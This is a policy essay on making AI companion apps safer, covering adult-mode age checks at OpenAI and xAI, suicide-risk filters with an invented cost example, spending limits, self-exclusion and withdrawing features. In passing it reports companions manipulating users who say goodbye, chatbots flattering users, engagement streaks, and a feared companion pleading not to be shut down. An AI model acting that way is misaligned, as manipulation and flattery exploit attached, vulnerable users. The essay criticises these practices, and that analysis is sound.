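OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would allow verified adults to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. The entrepreneur Mark Cuban predicted that the plan could "backfire hard" because parents wouldn't trust the age filters, Fortune (2025) reported. In March 2026 the company put the plan on hold indefinitely, according to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed it, and that one warned of a "sexy suicide coach". By September the project still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content (Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026)).

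The age check was a large part of the problem. The Decoder reports that it mistook about 12% of minors for adults, while The Next Web (2026) puts the figure at about 10%. Roughly 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so a 12% error rate would class about 12 million of them as adults. All of them would have had access to the adult mode, though most might never look for erotic content.

Elon Musk's xAI went ahead without solving that problem. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that the company released sexualised companions and loosened its limits on sexual material despite internal warnings. Herald Business repeats an account from two former employees that over half the traffic to its chatbot, Grok, involves adult content. Grok's current terms, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*, set a minimum age of 13. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Grok with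 accounts for ages 13 to 17 and found that the website didn't check ages and the app accepted any age a user entered. So teenagers could easily reach the erotic companions. In November 2026 two attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images (Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026)).

Grok probably keeps some adults away from smaller apps, since two of the six people who told Lee and colleagues about moving a companion chose Grok. But it also lets in 13-year-olds, so it isn't a responsible service, however many adults keep using it.

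Character.AI and Replika fall between these extremes. Character.AI still admits adults, though some users have complained that its filters block mild affection. Replika restored erotic roleplay a month after removing it, but only for people who had joined before the change. None of the four companies set out to test whether an adult mode keeps people off less safe apps, so their experience can't show how many users a well-run adult mode would retain.

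A provider can put off fewer adults by asking for strong proof of age only from those who turn on adult mode. If 100,000 of its 1 million adult users want explicit roleplay, the other 900,000 never face the stricter check. This is harder under New York's law, which ties a dozen features to age. Adult mode should also require a fresh login, so that a child who borrows a parent's phone doesn't find it open.

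The version for minors has to work too. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, Constantin (2026) describes how OpenAI began in August to move every under-18 it detects to a version without romantic language or implied feelings. Two months later, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that Common Sense Media had found the guardrails weren't working as promised. A provider should have outsiders test both versions before it opens the adult one.

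### Acting on signs of risk

The simplest safeguard is to block a subject, but this blocks a love scene between two contented adults as well as a conversation that is harming someone. A service can instead allow the subject and respond when a particular user shows signs of being in trouble.

Long hours alone are a poor indicator of problematic use. Namvarpour and colleagues describe an approach that looks instead for negative consequences, loss of control and the loss of activities a person values. By that standard, Dale's nightly conversation with Wren is no cause for concern, but missing shifts because he couldn't stop would be. A provider could automatically analyse conversations for these signs, but many users would resent that. It could also occasionally ask users how things are going, which is less intrusive but relies on them to admit that they have lost control.

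A suicidal user needs more than a phone number shown once. Fraser and colleagues find that the known tragedies share features including emotionally intense conversations, reinforcement of harmful beliefs and no effective interruption or referral to a person. Common Sense Media found that Grok offered help only when testers mentioned self-harm explicitly. A more careful response would be to ask directly about suicide, stop any roleplay that encourages it, give local crisis contacts and return to the subject later in the conversation.

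Switching a conversation to a safer model can backfire. According to Do and colleagues, when ChatGPT began doing this with emotional conversations, some users complained that it interrupted established chats and took them away from the model they preferred. A companion company could have the safer model keep the character's name and manner, and could tell users in advance that the switch may happen.

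OpenAI also sends limited alerts to parents with linked accounts in a few high-risk situations. An adult could choose a friend to receive similar alerts, as long as they set this up before a crisis. The friend shouldn't be able to read the conversations, or few people would agree to the alerts.

### Two safety filters compared

Suppose a provider with 1 million weekly adult users must choose between two filters for suicide risk. The broad filter flags any despairing language, while the narrow one flags a chat only when several signs appear together. With either filter, a flag interrupts the chat. The 0.15% in the table is the rate that Fraser and colleagues apply to ChatGPT's users, and the rate on a companion app could well be higher. The other assumptions are invented, and the example assumes that nobody leaves after a correct flag.

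| | Broad filter | Narrow filter |
|---|---|---|
| Users with a risky chat each week (0.15%, one chat each) | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Risky chats caught (invented) | 95% | 80% |
| Other users wrongly flagged each week (invented) | 2% | 0.2% |
| Wrongly flagged users who leave (invented) | 5% | 5% |
| **Risky chats caught each week** | 1,425 | 1,200 |
| **False alarms each week** | 19,970 | 1,997 |
| **Users lost each week** | About 1,000 | About 100 |

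Risky chats are so rare that most flags from either filter are wrong. Only 7% of the broad filter's flags are correct, compared with 38% of the narrow filter's.

Each week, the broad filter catches 225 more risky chats than the narrow one but drives away about 900 more users. If nobody new joins, the provider loses about 51,000 users in a year with the broad filter and 5,000 with the narrow one. If those who leave are at average risk, the broad filter still catches more at the end of the year, roughly 1,350 risky chats a week against 1,190. But people who often write about despair are more likely to set off a false alarm, and they may also be more likely to have a real crisis later. If the leavers' risk is more than about 3.4 times the average, the narrow filter catches more by the end of the year, because so many people who need help have left the app with the broad filter.

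How a provider responds to a flagged chat can matter more than which filter it uses. Suppose it only added crisis contacts below the reply and let the chat continue, and 0.5% of wrongly flagged users then left instead of 5%. With the broad filter, it would lose about 100 users a week, the same as with the narrow filter and interruptions, and would still catch 225 more risky chats. A provider could therefore show contacts whenever the broad filter flags a chat and interrupt only when the narrow one does too. The leaving rates here are invented, but a provider could measure real ones by randomly assigning users to the two responses.

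### Breaks, spending limits and self-exclusion

Reminders to take a break are easy to add, but they may not change much. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) studied a related idea with 45 frequent users of general chatbots over two weeks. Their browser tool used a second model to check each exchange for 14 kinds of problem, such as flattery and overconfidence, and put a small notice under the reply. Nearly all the users said they became more aware of AI's risks, but their behaviour didn't necessarily change visibly. One person did report putting less emotion into messages after noticing how often the chatbot flattered them.

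The study did not cover break reminders or companion apps. The same notices would be tiresome on a companion app, because one category covers any reply in which an AI claims human feelings. Elangovan and colleagues also cite research showing that people start to ignore repeated warnings, and that stronger interruptions may work better but annoy users. Companion apps could let users choose a time for the chat to close, which would interrupt only those who had chosen it.

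OpenAI already has such a tool for families. Parents can block access to ChatGPT during Quiet Hours (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). Elgan argues that the teen version proves the company can turn harmful features off and chooses to leave them on for adults. That goes too far, since many adults want a chatbot that sounds affectionate, but OpenAI could offer adults the teen settings.

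Spending limits would matter most to a few customers, such as the Imagime user who spent $18,000. A provider could ask everyone to set a monthly limit before their first payment, then let them lower it immediately but make them wait a few days to raise it. The Dutch deposit limits suggest that this can reduce total spending even if some of it moves offshore, though a tax rise there may also have contributed. The limit should cover extras such as gifts and images but not basic conversation, so that users who reach it can still talk to their companion.

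Self-exclusion is harder to copy from gambling, because companion apps have no shared register like GAMSTOP. Companies could create one, but it would list people who struggle with AI relationships, and a leak could humiliate them. It also wouldn't cover offshore apps, and some locked-out users would search for those, as Harriet did with casinos. A provider can at least stop all marketing to users who exclude themselves and point them to support when the lock begins.

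A lock should normally freeze the companion rather than delete it, because people who fear losing a character may never set one. Other users can stop only if the companion is deleted. Namvarpour and colleagues cite research that found users struggle both to keep histories they value and to remove sensitive disclosures, so an app should offer both freezing and deletion.

### Letting people end a conversation

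Time limits achieve little on an app that prompts people to return. Common Sense Media found that Grok encouraged use with push notifications and with streaks, which reward people for returning regularly. A companion can answer a goodbye warmly without the manipulation that De Freitas found in many replies, and a provider can test for that manipulation with scripted farewells before each update.

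Unprompted messages need more care because some users value them. At least one person who rebuilt a companion at home missed getting them. An app could send these messages only to users who ask for them, at times they choose, and never to someone who has set a lock.

These rules will erode if managers reward staff for time users spend in the app. The Washington Post reports that Musk championed a measure called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people talk to Grok. A provider could instead track how many users keep to the limits they set for themselves. Some users would then spend less time and money on the app, and the lost revenue is a reason not to rely on the company's goodwill alone.

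### Withdrawing a feature

Companies will sometimes have to remove a feature that people love, because a law requires it or the feature is dangerous. They rarely do it well. Of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues compared, 22 came without any practical help for users. The researchers mainly recommend that companies ask beforehand whether a change will break a user's relationship with their companion, even if the app keeps running, and preserve everything they don't have to remove.

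**Notice.** A useful announcement explains what will change, for whom and when. Chai's users discovered some limits mid-chat and got an explanation later, partly through Reddit comments. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which users felt less loss if they were warned that an AI interaction was about to end, especially the most attached users. In Do and colleagues' own Reddit data, notice made no clear difference on the first day. After events with inadequate notice, the odds that a post expressed depression then rose by about 1.4% a day relative to other events, though the interval includes zero. These findings don't establish how many days' notice is enough. An operator may have to remove a feature at once if it is putting people in danger, in which case the other steps matter more.

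When the chatbot company Inflection turned to business customers, it let people download their conversations. Companion users need more than the transcript. Yuan and colleagues found that Chinese users judged whether a companion was still the same by whether it could use their shared history, how it spoke, its attitude towards them, and whether familiar features still worked. An export should therefore also include the character description, instructions, memory notes, pictures and voice settings.

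Users can easily use the same file to recreate the companion on an uncensored model or an app that leaks data, but withholding it wouldn't prevent this, since determined users copy their chats by hand. The provider can explain the privacy risks when users download the file and recommend services that meet the same rules. It should also warn people who share a computer that the file contains intimate conversations.

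A provider that replaces a companion should let people try the replacement while the original still works. Doubao users doubted that they would find the same character on Maoxiang, because the two apps' servers weren't connected (Sixth Tone). If the law allows, the provider could also keep the old model available to existing users, as Replika did with its earlier version. When the maker of Moxie, a robot companion for children, ran out of money, it released OpenMoxie, software to preserve the robot's basic functions without the company's servers. That kept the companion working, but any protection that depended on the company would end with its service. A provider can also exploit users' attachment by charging for what used to be free.

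Chen Yu, who researches AI companionship at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that platforms should give users ways to mourn a lost companion, as well as to save memories and move characters. Chen said society doesn't recognise this grief, and that people can recover only when others acknowledge it. Research on Moxie's shutdown also recommended helping families find emotional closure. A company could offer a final conversation that users can schedule or skip. It must test that conversation carefully, because a companion that pleaded to stay would make the ending worse.

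**Help for distressed users.** The first two weeks probably matter most. In Do and colleagues' data, communities that got no practical help showed a larger initial jump in loneliness, but the difference shrank by about 3.8% a day. At that rate it would disappear after about ten days, although some of the loneliest people may have stopped posting. A provider should have trained staff available from the day of the announcement, keep crisis contacts visible and reply to people who write in, including those who have closed their accounts.

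### Whether a safer companion still sells dependence

A company that did all this would still earn money from people's attachment to software, and evidence is growing that such attachment can harm them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. The researchers adjusted for the many who dropped out, but people whose friendships were already fading may have turned to companions, so the survey doesn't prove that companions caused the lower wellbeing. Do and colleagues describe the wider evidence as mixed, with some experiments finding less loneliness and a longer one linking heavy chatbot use to more loneliness and dependence.

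Fraser and colleagues make the more fundamental objection that a company controlling an intimate relationship has power over the user even if every feature is safe. Crisis referrals and gentle goodbyes do not reduce that power.

Advocates of harm reduction, which tries to make a risky activity less dangerous for people who continue it, would reply that a regulated service should be compared with what these users would do without it. If Dale would replace a regulated Wren with an uncensored one, taking away the regulated version would remove the safeguards without ending his dependence.

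This reply is convincing for people who would move, but not for those who would have stopped, or who would never have started without a respectable app to try. Legal betting in New York may have drawn in new gamblers in the same way. Also, unlike most harm-reduction services, such as needle exchanges, a companion app that sells messages or gifts earns more from its most dependent users. A flat subscription with no paid extras weakens that incentive, though the company still gains when people can't bring themselves to cancel.

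Harm reduction therefore supports a companion service that keeps existing users safer without recruiting heavily or basing its prices on how attached they are. It doesn't support every company that claims to be reducing harm. Providers can warn that any new safeguard will send users offshore. This may be true of age checks, so regulators should ask how many adults abandoned the check and where those who answered a follow-up survey went. The warning is hardly plausible for other safeguards. For example, few adults would move to an offshore app because their old one stopped making them feel guilty for ending a conversation.
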